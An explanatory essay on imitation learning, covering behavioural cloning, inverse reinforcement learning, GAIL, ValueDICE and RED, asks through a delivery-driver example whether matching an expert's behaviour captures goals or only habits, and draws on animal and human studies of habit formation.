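# Whether copying an expert's behaviour captures the expert's goals or only the expert's habits

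## Learning from demonstrations when nobody states the goal

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from records of an expert's behaviour. Here, "expert" means whoever supplies the demonstrations, whether or not they act well. The expert may be a driver, a surgeon operating a robot by remote control, or another computer program. The system is trained to do what the expert would have done in the same circumstances, usually without being told what the behaviour is for.

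The main alternative to learning from demonstrations is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for the good ones. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes the two methods by whether a human helper scores the system's attempts or demonstrates the task. Scoring is often harder, for several reasons given in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robotics textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026). A designer has to turn preferences into a mathematical function, and a system that maximizes the function may exploit whatever the designer left out. Trial and error can also be expensive, or dangerous where a robot works close to people.

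*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives driving a car and tying a knot as examples of tasks that people can demonstrate but would struggle to score with a formula. One of the earliest successes of this approach was ALVINN, a driving system from 1988 whose neural network had a single hidden layer of five units. It learned to turn camera images into steering commands and went on to drive across North America. Demonstrations help even in games such as Go, where the score is unambiguous. The developers of AlphaGo, the program that beat a human master, first trained its network on human play, which greatly reduced the blind exploration it needed.

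Gammelli and colleagues also warn that imitation may perform poorly when the expert's behaviour is suboptimal or inconsistent. Many human experts behave this way, including the one described next.

### A driver with three roads

Each morning a delivery driver leaves the same depot for the same first stop. There are three ways to get there.

| Route | Minutes | Share of mornings | Mornings in 1,000 |
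|---|---|---|---|
| A, the usual road | 10 | 79.9% | 799 |
| B, a longer road | 15 | 20% | 200 |
| C, a forbidden shortcut across a pedestrian square | 6 | 0.1% | 1 |

The average trip takes 0.799 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.001 × 6 = 10.996 minutes, or about 11.0.

The record shows that the driver takes road B one morning in five, but not why. Perhaps the driver is sometimes distracted and misses the turning. Perhaps taking B is an old habit from when road A was closed. Or perhaps there is a school on road A and the driver prefers to keep the van away from it. The record lists only the date and the road taken each morning, so it looks the same in all three cases.

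### Policies, rewards and occupancy measures

Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the action taken. The definitions below follow *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to compare distributions of behaviour.

A state s describes the situation at one moment. A robot's state might include the angle of every joint, while the driver's problem has only one state, s = depot. An action a is something the agent can choose to do in a state, and the driver's options are a ∈ {A, B, C}. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The driver's policy is π(A | depot) = 0.799, π(B | depot) = 0.2 and π(C | depot) = 0.001.

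A reward R(s, a) is a number for how good it is to take action a in state s. If speed were all that counted, one could set R(depot, A) = −10, R(depot, B) = −15 and R(depot, C) = −6. Nobody has said that speed is all that counts. Discounting gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones, by means of a factor γ between 0 and 1. The sum of the discounted rewards is the return:

G = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

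With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred mornings away counts for about 37% of the same reward today.

The occupancy measure is less familiar, and more of the argument hangs on it. It gives how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, again with later steps discounted:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Zhu and colleagues call the occupancy measure the policy's "footprint". The factor (1 − γ) makes its numbers add up to 1. In a task with many states, the occupancy measure covers both where the agent goes and what it does there. The driver begins every morning in the same state, so here it is just the list 0.799, 0.2, 0.001.

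*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) builds on an older theorem that exactly one policy belongs to each occupancy measure. Matching the expert's occupancy measure therefore means matching the expert's policy, at least in the states the expert visits. A policy's expected return equals its average reward over the occupancy measure, divided by (1 − γ), so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward function R(s, a). If the driver's aims amount to some such R, a perfect copy serves them exactly as well as the driver does, even if training never identified R.

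### Measuring how far apart two behaviours are

Few copies are perfect, so one needs a number for how far a copy is from the original. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and its value depends on their order. For example, a copy of the driver might use A on 80% of mornings, B on 20%, and C never. With the driver as p and the copy as q, the divergence is infinite, because the copy gives probability zero to C, which the driver sometimes uses. With the two swapped, it is about 0.001 nats (the unit that comes with natural logarithms).

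The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693 nats. For the copy that never takes the shortcut, it is about 0.00035 nats. Ho and Ermon omit the two factors of 1/2 from their definition, so their values are twice as large.

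### From a record to a policy

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to use the record, is ordinary supervised learning. An engineer uses the recorded pairs of states and expert actions to fit a model that predicts the action from the state. A common loss is −ln π(a | s), averaged over the recorded pairs. On the driver's record, the policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies has the lowest loss. Tasks with many steps are harder because a small error takes the system to a state slightly unlike any the expert visited, where the model's predictions are worse and the next error is larger. Gammelli and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift. One remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, collects the states it reaches, and has the expert label each with the right action. The driver's problem has only one state, so covariate shift cannot occur.

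A second approach, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to infer the expert's goal. An engineer searches for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning to that reward to obtain a policy. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, which gives it little guidance at junctions the expert never passed. A learned reward might instead favour roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which exist all over the city. The reward may also suit a robot whose body differs from the expert's.

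This requires an assumption about the expert, usually that the demonstrations are at least approximately optimal for the reward in question, as Osa and colleagues state. Even then, many rewards fit the same behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal), so engineers need another rule for choosing among them. Exact optimality would be too strict an assumption for the driver. Someone who always picked a best road would use all three from the same state only if they were equally good, and it is hard to believe that the driver sees no difference between a road and a pedestrian square. Current methods therefore often assume a looser link between reward and behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines the task as finding a reward whose "soft-optimal" policy imitates the expert. Under such a policy, better actions are more likely, but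 worse ones keep some probability. Any such stated link between what an agent wants and what it does is called a rationality assumption.

Distribution matching trains a policy π to reproduce the expert's occupancy measure ρ_E, which describes how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there. The engineer chooses a divergence D and trains π to make D(ρ_π, ρ_E) small. Ho and Ermon's GAIL and the later ValueDICE both work this way. RED is closely related, but instead of minimizing a divergence it rewards the learner for keeping to states and actions like those in the demonstrations. Unlike cloning, which fits single decisions in states the expert visited, distribution matching also accounts for the states the learner reaches, so it usually needs a simulator or the real environment to practise in.

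Ho and Ermon arrived at matching through inverse reinforcement learning. They observed that many researchers learned a reward, computed the best policy for it, and then judged that policy by how well it imitated the expert, so they asked why the reward had to be learned at all. They proved that if the search allows every possible reward function, penalizes none, and assumes a soft-optimal expert, the resulting policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. In that limiting case, inferring the goal first produces the same behaviour as copying the expert directly. For the driver, the method would infer a reward under which a soft-optimal driver takes B on 20% of mornings, and it would infer the same reward whether B was a lapse, a habit or a kindness to schoolchildren. An inferred reward can depart from the recorded behaviour only if the engineer restricts the candidate rewards or assumes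 something more specific about the driver's errors.

Exact matching is also impractical, as Ho and Ermon themselves point out. A finite record omits things the expert sometimes does, and a model that matched it exactly would never do them. A record of 250 mornings, roughly a working year, has a 78% chance of containing no trip across the square. Practical methods allow a small divergence from the record and let the model fill in what is missing.

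### What a perfect copy leaves open

Suppose the copying succeeds anyway. The system takes roads A, B and C each as often as the driver does, and nobody watching the van in the morning could tell whether the system or the driver had chosen the route.

More data of the same kind would not reveal why the driver takes road B. The driver takes road A with probability 0.799, B with 0.2 and C with 0.001 whether the explanation is a lapse, habit or concern for the school, so by Bayes' rule observing more mornings would not change the odds between these explanations.

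The explanations still call for different replacements. If the mornings on B are lapses, the driver would presumably be glad of a system without them, and the copy wastes five minutes one day in five, or one minute a day on average. If the driver takes B for the sake of the school, a system changed to take A every day sends the van past the school gates on 201 more mornings in every 1,000. If a designer guesses that the aim is speed and has a system maximize it, the van crosses the pedestrian square every morning, in six minutes.

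Osa and colleagues describe a robot that learns from a person moving an arm around an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not register. The robot keeps making the detour after the obstacle is gone, because it has learned the movement but not its purpose.

Here, a goal is an outcome the expert acts to bring about, so the expert's behaviour changes when that outcome loses its value. A habit is behaviour that a situation triggers and that persists even when the outcome no longer matters. If a system is trained only on the record of the expert's behaviour, and its occupancy measure equals or comes close to the expert's, has it learned anything that would make its behaviour change when the expert's goals called for a change, or only how often the expert took each action in each situation?

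Critics of distribution matching argue that it captures the expert's habits, not the goals. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) separate learning "how" an expert solves a task from learning "why" the expert acts that way, and assign the second to inverse reinforcement learning. They also note that a learner can pick up a suboptimal expert's errors. On this view, the learner copies mistakes and quirks along with skill because nothing in its training distinguishes them.

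Defenders answer that the driver's aims have already shaped the record, including aims nobody thought to write down, such as staying off the square on 999 mornings in 1,000, so a faithful copy reproduces the effects of those aims without anyone having to name them. Defenders add that a copy of a person is bounded, and safer to build than a system that maximizes a guess at what the person wants.

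## How GAIL, RED and ValueDICE match an expert's behaviour

Whether the critics or the defenders are right depends partly on what the copying algorithms do. GAIL's derivation starts as a search for the expert's goal but ends with a method for copying the expert's behaviour.

### From an inferred cost to a matched distribution

Ho and Ermon work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed: c(s, a) = −R(s, a). In their setting, reinforcement learning takes a cost and returns the policy π that minimizes

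Σ ρ_π(s, a) c(s, a) − H(π)

The sum is the policy's average cost per step. H(π) is its entropy, the average of −ln π(a | s), which grows as the policy becomes more random. Subtracting it makes the result soft-optimal, so expensive actions keep some probability. (Ho and Ermon leave the factor (1 − γ) out of their occupancy measure. Including it, as here, only changes the units.)

Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way and looks for the cost c that maximizes

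min_π [ Σ ρ_π(s, a) c(s, a) − H(π) ] − Σ ρ_E(s, a) c(s, a) − ψ(c)

A cost function scores well under this formula if it is low for the expert and high for other policies. The engineer chooses the regularizer ψ(c), a convex penalty that discourages some cost functions or rules them out.

Both procedures turn out to operate on a single function:

L(π, c) = −H(π) − ψ(c) + Σ c(s, a) [ρ_π(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)]

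Inverse reinforcement learning picks the cost c for which the minimum of L over all policies is largest. Reinforcement learning then picks the policy that minimizes L at that c. Because L is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost, a minimax theorem allows the engineer to swap the order. The engineer can first find the cost that maximizes L for each policy, and then choose the policy with the smallest maximum. Entropy is strictly concave, so only one policy qualifies, and it is the same one that the original order produces.

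For a given policy, the worst case over costs is

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max_c { Σ c(s, a) [ρ_π(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)] − ψ(c) }

Mathematicians call ψ* the convex conjugate of ψ. Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning therefore yields the policy that minimizes

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π)

This is Ho and Ermon's Proposition 3.2, and it contains no cost function. Inferring the expert's costs and then training a policy to minimise them is equivalent to bringing the policy's occupancy measure close to the expert's, as measured by ψ*, with a bonus for randomness.

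Their Corollary 3.2.1 covers the case in which ψ is constant, so that no cost is penalized. If the copy takes road B more often than the driver does, the maximization can raise B's cost without limit, which makes ψ* infinite. If the copy takes B too seldom, lowering B's cost without limit has the same effect. ψ* is finite only when the policy's occupancy measure equals the expert's, so the match is exact.

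### The recovered cost is a price

The corollary has a second reading that bears more directly on whether the method has found a goal. Minimizing −H(π) subject to ρ_π(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) for every state and action is a constrained optimization problem, which is usually solved by attaching a multiplier to each constraint to penalize violations. Ho and Ermon show that the costs c(s, a) are these multipliers. Older inverse reinforcement learning algorithms find them iteratively. They solve the reinforcement learning problem with the current costs, raise the cost of whatever the policy does more often than the expert, lower the cost of whatever it does less often, and solve again. These algorithms are slow because every adjustment needs a full run of reinforcement learning.

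For the delivery driver the prices are easy to compute. With one state, a soft-optimal policy chooses each road with probability proportional to e^(−c), so the cost of a road must be −ln of its frequency, plus a constant. Setting road A at zero gives ln(0.799/0.2) ≈ 1.39 for B and ln(0.799/0.001) ≈ 6.68 for C. The shortcut is the fastest road and comes out by far the most expensive, which looks like knowledge of the rule about pedestrians. But the number 6.68 is only the driver's frequency on another scale. A driver who avoided the square because of a superstition would have produced the same price. (Whether the entropy term brings a rationality assumption in by the back door is a question for a later section.)

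Restricting the costs can give a different answer. Older apprenticeship learning methods consider only costs built from a few chosen features, so the copy needs to match only the expert's averages on those features. Suppose trip time is the only feature. The driver's average is 10.996 minutes, and the most random policy with that average takes A on 32% of mornings, B on 41% and C on 27%. This policy counts as a perfect match, yet it crosses the pedestrian square more than once a week. Ho and Ermon point out that such methods fail to imitate the expert when the permitted costs cannot explain the expert's behaviour.

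### GAIL's discriminator game

With no penalty on costs the match is exact but impractical, and with a handful of features it may be poor. Ho and Ermon designed a regularizer between the two. It permits any cost that is negative everywhere, and it penalizes costs close to zero on the pairs of state and action that the expert uses. Its conjugate is

max_D { E_π[ln D(s, a)] + E_E[ln(1 − D(s, a))] }

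where E_π and E_E average over the copy's and the expert's behaviour. D is a classifier, or discriminator, whose output between 0 and 1 estimates the probability that a given pair came from the copy. Up to a constant, the value of this maximum is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures.

Training alternates between updating two networks, the discriminator and the policy. The engineer first records what the current policy does in the environment. A gradient step then makes the discriminator better at telling these records from the expert's, and a reinforcement learning step improves the policy, with ln D(s, a) as the cost. The best possible discriminator is D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E). The following table uses this formula to give the costs for a copy of the driver that starts by choosing roads at random.

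| Road | Copy | Driver | D | Cost, ln D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3% | 79.9% | 0.294 | −1.22 |
| B | 33.3% | 20% | 0.625 | −0.47 |
| C | 33.3% | 0.1% | 0.997 | −0.003 |

Road A now has the lowest cost, so the copy takes it more often. If it overshoots, taking A on 90% of mornings and B on 10%, then D is 0.53 for A and 0.33 for B, and B has the lower cost. The costs stop changing only when the copy takes each road as often as the driver does. D is then 0.5 and the cost is −0.69 for every road, including the one across the square.

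So a GAIL run that succeeds completely ends with a constant discriminator, and the resulting cost can't rank one action above another or reveal the driver's aims. The costs of 1.39 and 6.68 were needed only to stop the entropy bonus from pulling the copy away from the expert's behaviour. Ho and Ermon switched that bonus off in all but one of their tasks, which removed the need for different costs.

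### ValueDICE and the disappearing reward

GAIL needs fresh experience of the current policy at every update. For a simulated humanoid, Ho and Ermon used 1,500 rounds of 50,000 steps, or 75 million steps of practice. In *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019) set out to match the same occupancy measures without collecting fresh experience at every update. Their method, ValueDICE, minimizes the KL divergence with the copy first, KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E). This divergence is close to zero, its best value, for a copy that never uses the shortcut, but infinite for one that tries a road the driver never took.

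Minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing a return in which each step earns ln(ρ_E/ρ_π). If the copy takes B on 30% of mornings and the driver on 20%, B earns ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ −0.41. To compute that ratio one has to know how often the copy does each thing, which again requires practice. Kostrikov and colleagues avoid the practice in two steps. They first rewrite the divergence with an auxiliary function x:

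−KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = min_x { ln E_E[e^x(s, a)] − E_π[x(s, a)] }

The best x is ln(ρ_π/ρ_E), plus a constant. The average over the expert's behaviour comes straight from the record, but E_π[x] still needs samples from the copy. They then change variables and write x as the difference between the values of a new function ν at successive steps:

x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ the action the copy would take there. Averaged over the copy's whole discounted future, almost everything cancels. The γν subtracted at one step reappears as the ν added at the next, until only the starting point survives:

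E_π[x(s, a)] = (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀, a₀)]

The complete objective is now

max_π min_ν { ln E_E[e^(ν(s, a) − γ E ν(s′, a′))] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀, a₀)] }

It can be computed entirely from the expert's record, a list of starting states and the copy's own choice of actions, which a computer can work out without moving a robot. The function ν is also a value function, because it adds up the discounted future log ratios ln(ρ_π/ρ_E). Ordinary reinforcement learning would first estimate a reward and then learn such a function from it, whereas ValueDICE learns ν directly, without a separate reward. Once the copy matches the driver, every log ratio is zero.

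Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, criticize ways in which the working algorithm departs from this derivation. It estimates the logarithm of an average from small batches, which gives biased gradients. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledged this bias and found it harmless in their tests. When the expert's record is short, they also mix in the copy's own past experience, which makes up a tenth of each mixture. Sun and colleagues object that this changes the problem and removes the guarantee of recovering the expert. The objection is too strong if the problem can be solved exactly, because two mixtures that share the same added tenth are equal only if the rest is equal. It is more serious when training stops early, because the copy and the expert can differ more than the mixtures do.

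Their remaining objection is that the cancellation leaves a term in γᵀ if an episode stops at step T. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 0.6 after 50 steps and 0.00004 after 1,000, so the error matters mostly for a copy that keeps falling over early.

### RED rewards staying on familiar ground

*Random Expert Distillation* (RED; Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) estimates only the support of the expert's behaviour, meaning the set of state-action pairs that the expert uses at all, and doesn't compare how often pairs occur. In the ideal version, the reward is 1 for pairs in the support and 0 for all others.

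To estimate the support, the engineer creates a neural network with random weights and never changes them. A second network learns to reproduce the random network's output, but only on pairs from the demonstrations. Its predictions are good on pairs resembling the ones it has practised on and poor elsewhere, so the squared error L(s, a) indicates how unfamiliar a pair is. The reward is

r(s, a) = exp(−σ L(s, a))

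with σ set so that most demonstrated pairs earn nearly 1. This reward is fixed before the policy starts to learn, whereas GAIL's changes at every round. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid the instability that comes with a moving target.

Wang and colleagues say that they "do not explicitly aim to match" the expert's policy exactly. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, staying inside the support is enough to copy it. But they note that a random expert may eventually use every action in every state, which makes the reward flat. They reply that behavioural cloning would work with that much data. That is a fair answer about which method to use, though in giving it they concede that more evidence about a random expert can make RED's reward less informative.

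The driver is a random expert in this sense. The next table compares two records of the driver's choices. One is long enough to show all three roads at their true frequencies. The other covers 250 mornings, 200 on A and 50 on B. The comparison assumes that training succeeds and leaves out the entropy bonus.

| Method | Long record | 250 mornings |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | A 79.9%, B 20%, C 0.1% | A 80%, B 20% |
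| ValueDICE | A 79.9%, B 20%, C 0.1% | A 80%, B 20% |
| RED | any mix of A, B and C | any mix of A and B |

GAIL and ValueDICE match how often the driver does each thing, while RED only separates what the driver has been known to do from everything else. On the long record, RED would reward a van that crossed the square every day as highly as one that always took A, and the policy it learned would depend on where training began.

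### A guarantee for every reward at once

Matching frequencies buys something that RED's boundary does not. Write J(π) for a policy's expected return, which is Σ ρ_π(s, a) R(s, a) / (1 − γ). Suppose no reward is larger than R_max in size, whether positive or negative. Subtracting the expert's return from the copy's gives

|J(π) − J(π_E)| ≤ R_max/(1 − γ) · Σ |ρ_π(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)| = 2R_max/(1 − γ) · TV(ρ_π, ρ_E)

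TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The argument doesn't depend on the choice of reward R, so the bound holds at once for speed, fuel, pedestrian safety and aims the driver has never put into words. No bound of this kind can be tighter, because it is reached by a reward of +R_max for whatever the copy does more often than the expert and −R_max for whatever it does less often.

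*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives bounds for both cloning and occupancy matching when rewards are no larger than 1. A cloned policy's error in choosing actions, measured in the states the expert visits, can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², while an error in the occupancy measure can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, those factors are 10,000 and 100.

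The copy that uses A on 80% of mornings, B on 20% and C never has a total variation distance of 0.001 from the driver. If the reward is minus the minutes driven, no reward exceeds 15 in magnitude, so the average trip can differ by at most 2 × 15 × 0.001 = 0.03 minutes, or 1.8 seconds. The actual difference is about a quarter of a second. A policy that always takes B, which RED would accept, is at a distance of 0.8, and its average trip is four minutes longer.

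GAIL and ValueDICE minimize other divergences, but these also bound total variation (TV), which is at most √(KL/2) for the KL divergence and at most √(2·JS) for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. However, an engineer can measure only the distance to the recorded demonstrations, and a short recording may not closely match the expert's overall behaviour.

The guarantee is also relative to the expert, so a copy that repeats the driver's lapses satisfies the bound perfectly. It holds only in the same environment, because an occupancy measure depends on both the policy's actions and how the environment responds to them. A later section covers what happens when the environment changes.

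A less obvious condition is that the reward must depend only on the state as the engineer has recorded it. Suppose the school holds outdoor events on one morning in five, and the driver takes B on exactly those mornings. The recorded state is just "depot", so the copy takes B on one morning in five at random. In every 1,000 mornings, it drives past about 160 of the 200 events, while the driver drove past none. The frequencies match, but the guarantee does not apply because "event today" is not part of the recorded state.

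### What the experiments measured

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, most of them in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed figures learn to walk, hop or reach. They thinned each demonstration to about 50 state-action pairs. In the hopping task, with four demonstrations, GAIL scored 3,614, the expert 3,571 and behavioural cloning 51. On the humanoid, with 80 demonstrations, GAIL scored 10,201, the expert 9,575 and behavioural cloning 1,397. Behavioural cloning outscored GAIL only on Reacher, a task of moving an arm to a target. With four demonstrations, it scored −11 there, while GAIL's best setting scored −32.

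Kostrikov and colleagues reused these demonstrations. With only one demonstration, ValueDICE equalled or beat the strongest earlier method on every task except walking. With ten, cloning recovered the expert's performance too. GAIL did not improve in the small amount of practice it was given.

"Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching", which introduced ValueDICE, also tests the method in a toy world whose states form a ring. The agent can step clockwise or anticlockwise, and the expert's record covers only three neighbouring states. ValueDICE learned to return to those states from anywhere on the ring, although no demonstration showed how. This is useful, and behavioural cloning would not produce it. But in unfamiliar states the agent is trained to get back to matching the expert's behaviour, whether or not the expert would have wanted that.

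Wang and colleagues reported that RED equalled or beat GAIL on four of five MuJoCo tasks. The comparison was uneven, because RED learned from complete demonstrations of 1,000 state-action pairs, while the GAIL scores are identical, down to the standard deviations, to those Ho and Ermon had obtained from thinned demonstrations. A year later, the same researchers tested RED on thinned data in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2020). RED's best of five runs scored 1,057 at hopping, where GAIL scored 3,827, and about zero at running, where GAIL scored 4,605.

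RED's best-known result comes from a driving simulator, where it learned from a single human demonstration. The person drove down a straight three-lane track at about 100 km/h, avoiding randomly placed obstacles. The score is the distance covered before a collision, measured over five runs on the same track.

| Method | Average | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 7485 | 0 | 7485 |
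| RED | 4825 | 1552 | 7485 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1033 | 474 | 1956 |
| GAIL | 795 | 395 | 1576 |

Wang and colleagues observed that each time the discriminator changed, GAIL lost the ability to avoid an obstacle it had already learned to avoid. RED and a close variant had an advantage, however, because they were the only methods with an extra penalty for ending a run in an unfamiliar situation, which on this track usually means a crash. With five runs and one driver, the table supports little beyond the claim that RED can work from very little human data. When a person supplied ten landings of a simulated spacecraft for the 2020 paper, the order reversed. The human averaged 254, GAIL 258, cloning 100 and RED 14.

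None of these scores can distinguish a copied goal from a copied habit. Ho and Ermon trained the MuJoCo experts by reinforcement learning on the task's own cost function, then used the same cost function to grade the copies. In 2020 Wang and colleagues gave the practical reason for not using people, which is that humans find these tasks difficult to demonstrate. The trained experts may well have had quirks of gait, but they had no unstated preferences and no habits left over from past circumstances, such as a road closure. A copy that had grasped the purpose of walking would score the same as one that had memorized the movements. The two tests with human experts do not help, because a copy could drive far without a crash or land safely whether or not it had also picked up the person's habits, such as a favourite lane.

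### What work of 2025 and 2026 has changed

*Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2025) proposes a fix for RED's weakness with distant starting points. If the untrained policy behaves nothing like the expert, RED's reward is close to zero everywhere and doesn't show the learner how to improve. The new method estimates the learner's own distribution alongside the expert's, and rewards the learner for resembling the expert and for moving away from pairs it has already visited. RED discards frequency information, but the new method adds a correction to the reward based on how often each pair occurs in the data. On the driver's long record, this correction would favour A over B and B over C.

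The method works inside a world model, a learned simulation of how the environment responds. On six robot manipulation tasks, with 100 demonstrations each, it succeeded 81% to 99% of the time. It pulled an object with a stick in 92% of attempts, compared with 13% for an adversarial method that also used a world model and 2% for cloning. The demonstrations still came from a trained agent, so these results are no better than the older ones for telling whether a method learned the expert's goals or only its habits.

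Bergerault and colleagues (2026) found a more basic limit in settings where several agents interact. Their experts are at a Nash equilibrium, so no agent could gain by changing its own behaviour while the others kept to theirs. If the experts' behaviour reaches every possible state, matching their joint occupancy measure exactly also gives an equilibrium. But if some states go unvisited, an exact match can still leave an agent able to gain an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ) by deviating, which is the worst possible result up to a constant factor.

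For example, two delivery firms may share a loading bay and never overstay, because each would block the bay for a week if the other did. The record therefore contains no blocked bays. A copy of both firms can reproduce this record exactly without learning to retaliate, in which case the first party to overstay could keep the bay indefinitely. This does not contradict the guarantee, which compares returns only while everyone keeps to the copied behaviour. Once one party adapts, the others face a new environment. The threat of retaliation kept both firms from overstaying, but the occupancy measure gives it no weight because neither firm ever had to carry it out.

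Bergerault and colleagues also find that copying is safe when each expert's behaviour is best for that expert whatever the others do. With n agents and a cloning error of ε, no agent can then gain more than 2nε/(1 − γ)² by deviating. This condition would hold for firms that left the bay promptly because they had other deliveries to make.

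## How to tell a goal from a habit, a mistake or a quirk

A record of an expert's behaviour may never show whether the expert was pursuing a goal or following a habit. The difference lies in what the expert would do if conditions changed, and conditions may not have changed during the recording. Psychologists get round this by changing the conditions themselves.

### Four notions and what separates them

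A goal is an outcome the expert acts to bring about, and a habit is behaviour that a situation triggers. Goal-directed behaviour changes if the outcome loses its value or the action stops producing it, whereas a habit persists, at least until new experience weakens it.

Let v be the value the expert places on an outcome and p the probability that the action brings it about. The expert's policy is π_E(a | s, v, p), which varies with v and p if the action is goal-directed and stays the same if it is a habit. Someone who records the expert only while v = v₀ and p = p₀ gets samples only from π_E(a | s, v₀, p₀). A copy can match those samples perfectly and still respond differently from the expert when v or p changes.

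A mistake is an action that serves the expert's own goals worse than another available action would have, given what the expert could have known. A driver who takes the usual road and meets an unforeseeable fallen tree hasn't made a mistake. Identifying a mistake requires some idea of the goals, because taking road B is a mistake for a driver in a hurry but a success for one who wants to avoid the school. An idiosyncrasy, or quirk, is a regular feature of one expert's behaviour that the task doesn't require. Watching several experts will reveal a quirk but won't show whether it expresses a preference.

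These categories overlap. If the driver takes road B out of a habit left over from an old closure, and would rather arrive early, then taking B is a habit, a mistake and a quirk. If the driver takes B for the sake of the school, the choice is still a quirk, but it serves a goal.

### Devaluing the outcome or breaking its link to the action

A rat may press a lever to get food, or merely because the lever is there. To find out which, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press for one type of food and gave them another type for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and other rats an aversion to the free food. When the rats were returned to the lever, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

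The rats got no food during the test, so they could not learn then that pressing the lever now led to food they disliked. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food. The control rats had developed a similarly strong aversion, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference.

In 1982 Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. In 1985 Dickinson proposed that a rat that presses at a high and steady rate rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so it stops experiencing any link between how much it presses and how much food it gets.

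The other standard test, contingency degradation, leaves the outcome's value alone and weakens that link. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* measures it as

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Free rewards raise the probability of reward without the action, which lowers ΔP. If rewards come more often without the action than with it, ΔP is negative, and an agent that acts for the reward should stop taking the action.

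In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of test to 27 mice that had learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Some had trained for two days on the final schedule, and others for seven. After drinking their fill of the flavour they had been earning, the briefly trained mice pressed less, while the overtrained mice pressed as much as before. The experimenters then delivered the drink every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, which restarted the 20-second wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so lost rewards. When the experimenters inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the overtrained mice became sensitive to both changes again, which suggests they still knew what the lever was for.

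Long training does not always produce habits. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats still pressed less for alcohol when they had just had access to it, after at least 100 training sessions. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many other studies failed to produce habits through extensive training. The number of repetitions in a record is therefore a poor guide to whether the behaviour is a habit.

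For the delivery driver, a school holiday is a contingency test. In term time, the van avoids the children only if it takes road B. In the holidays the children are away, so the van avoids them on either road and ΔP falls to zero. A satnav announcement just before the turning for road A would test for lapses of attention. The table gives the share of mornings on road B, assuming that a single explanation accounts for all of them and that the announcement doesn't break the habit.

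| Condition | Lapses | Old habit | Concern for the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| School holidays | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Satnav announces the turning | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Two changes are enough to separate the three explanations, which we could not tell apart by observing any number of ordinary mornings. A copy whose only recorded state is "depot" takes road B on 20% of mornings in every row, exactly as the driver with the old habit would. The behaviour works like a habit in the copy, whatever caused it in the driver. This is the most defensible form of the critics' claim, and it holds only if the copy has no access to the things that changed.

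### Habits are hard to produce in people

The experiment has mostly failed in humans. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts to create habits by overtraining. In one, students practised pressing a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist, for either 6 or 99 trials. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and watched whether students still pressed to protect it. Extra practice did not make people more likely to persist in any of the five experiments. Two of them repeated the only published study that had found such an effect.

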